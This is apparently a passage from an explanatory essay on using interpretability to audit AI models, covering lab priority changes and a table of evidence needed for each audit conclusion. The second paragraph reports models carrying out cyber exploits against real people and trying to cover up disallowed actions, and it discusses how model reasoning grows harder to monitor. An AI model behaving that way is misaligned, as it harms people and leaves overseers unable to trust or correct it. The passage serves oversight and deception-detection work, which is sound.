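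Laboratories now want more from interpretability tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards practical problems on which it can measure progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to break models down completely into understandable components, but it now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of incidents.

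Two of Lindsey's reasons bear on audits. First, newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without visible reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, models have already misbehaved seriously, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. As written reasoning becomes less informative, they will have less to check a reading of the model's internals against, so a mistaken label will be harder to notice.

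### Matching the check to the conclusion

An auditor doesn't need the full protocol for every label. The amount of checking depends on what the auditor intends to conclude.

| Conclusion | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| "This transcript deserves a closer look." | Only a label that turns up useful leads more often than chance, because other evidence will decide |
| "The model deceived the user here." | The feature's firing rate on matched honest transcripts and on honest text about deception, and evidence that the model had the facts right |
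| "The model did not deceive the user here." | The feature's catch rate on known lies of the same kind, in the same language and format |
| "The model has no feature for this." | A search that doesn't use labels, such as a probe trained on examples, repeated on other dictionaries |
| "This feature causes the behaviour." | Removal at normal strength, an outcome scored against known answers, and equal edits to other features active on the same text |
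| "This feature has no effect on the behaviour." | Proof that the edit changed something, enough trials to detect a partial effect, and a test of the likely substitutes together |
| "The model's statements about itself are honest." | The same edits on questions about itself and its situation whose answers the auditor knows |

Auditors will most often want to report that nothing is wrong, and that conclusion needs the most data. If a feature fires on 29 known lies in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar lies, because a feature with a lower catch rate would fire on all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, the auditor needs 299 honest transcripts with no false alarms. The known lies also have to resemble the ones the auditor is worried about. If nobody has yet seen the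 tendency in a real model, someone will first have to train a model to have it.
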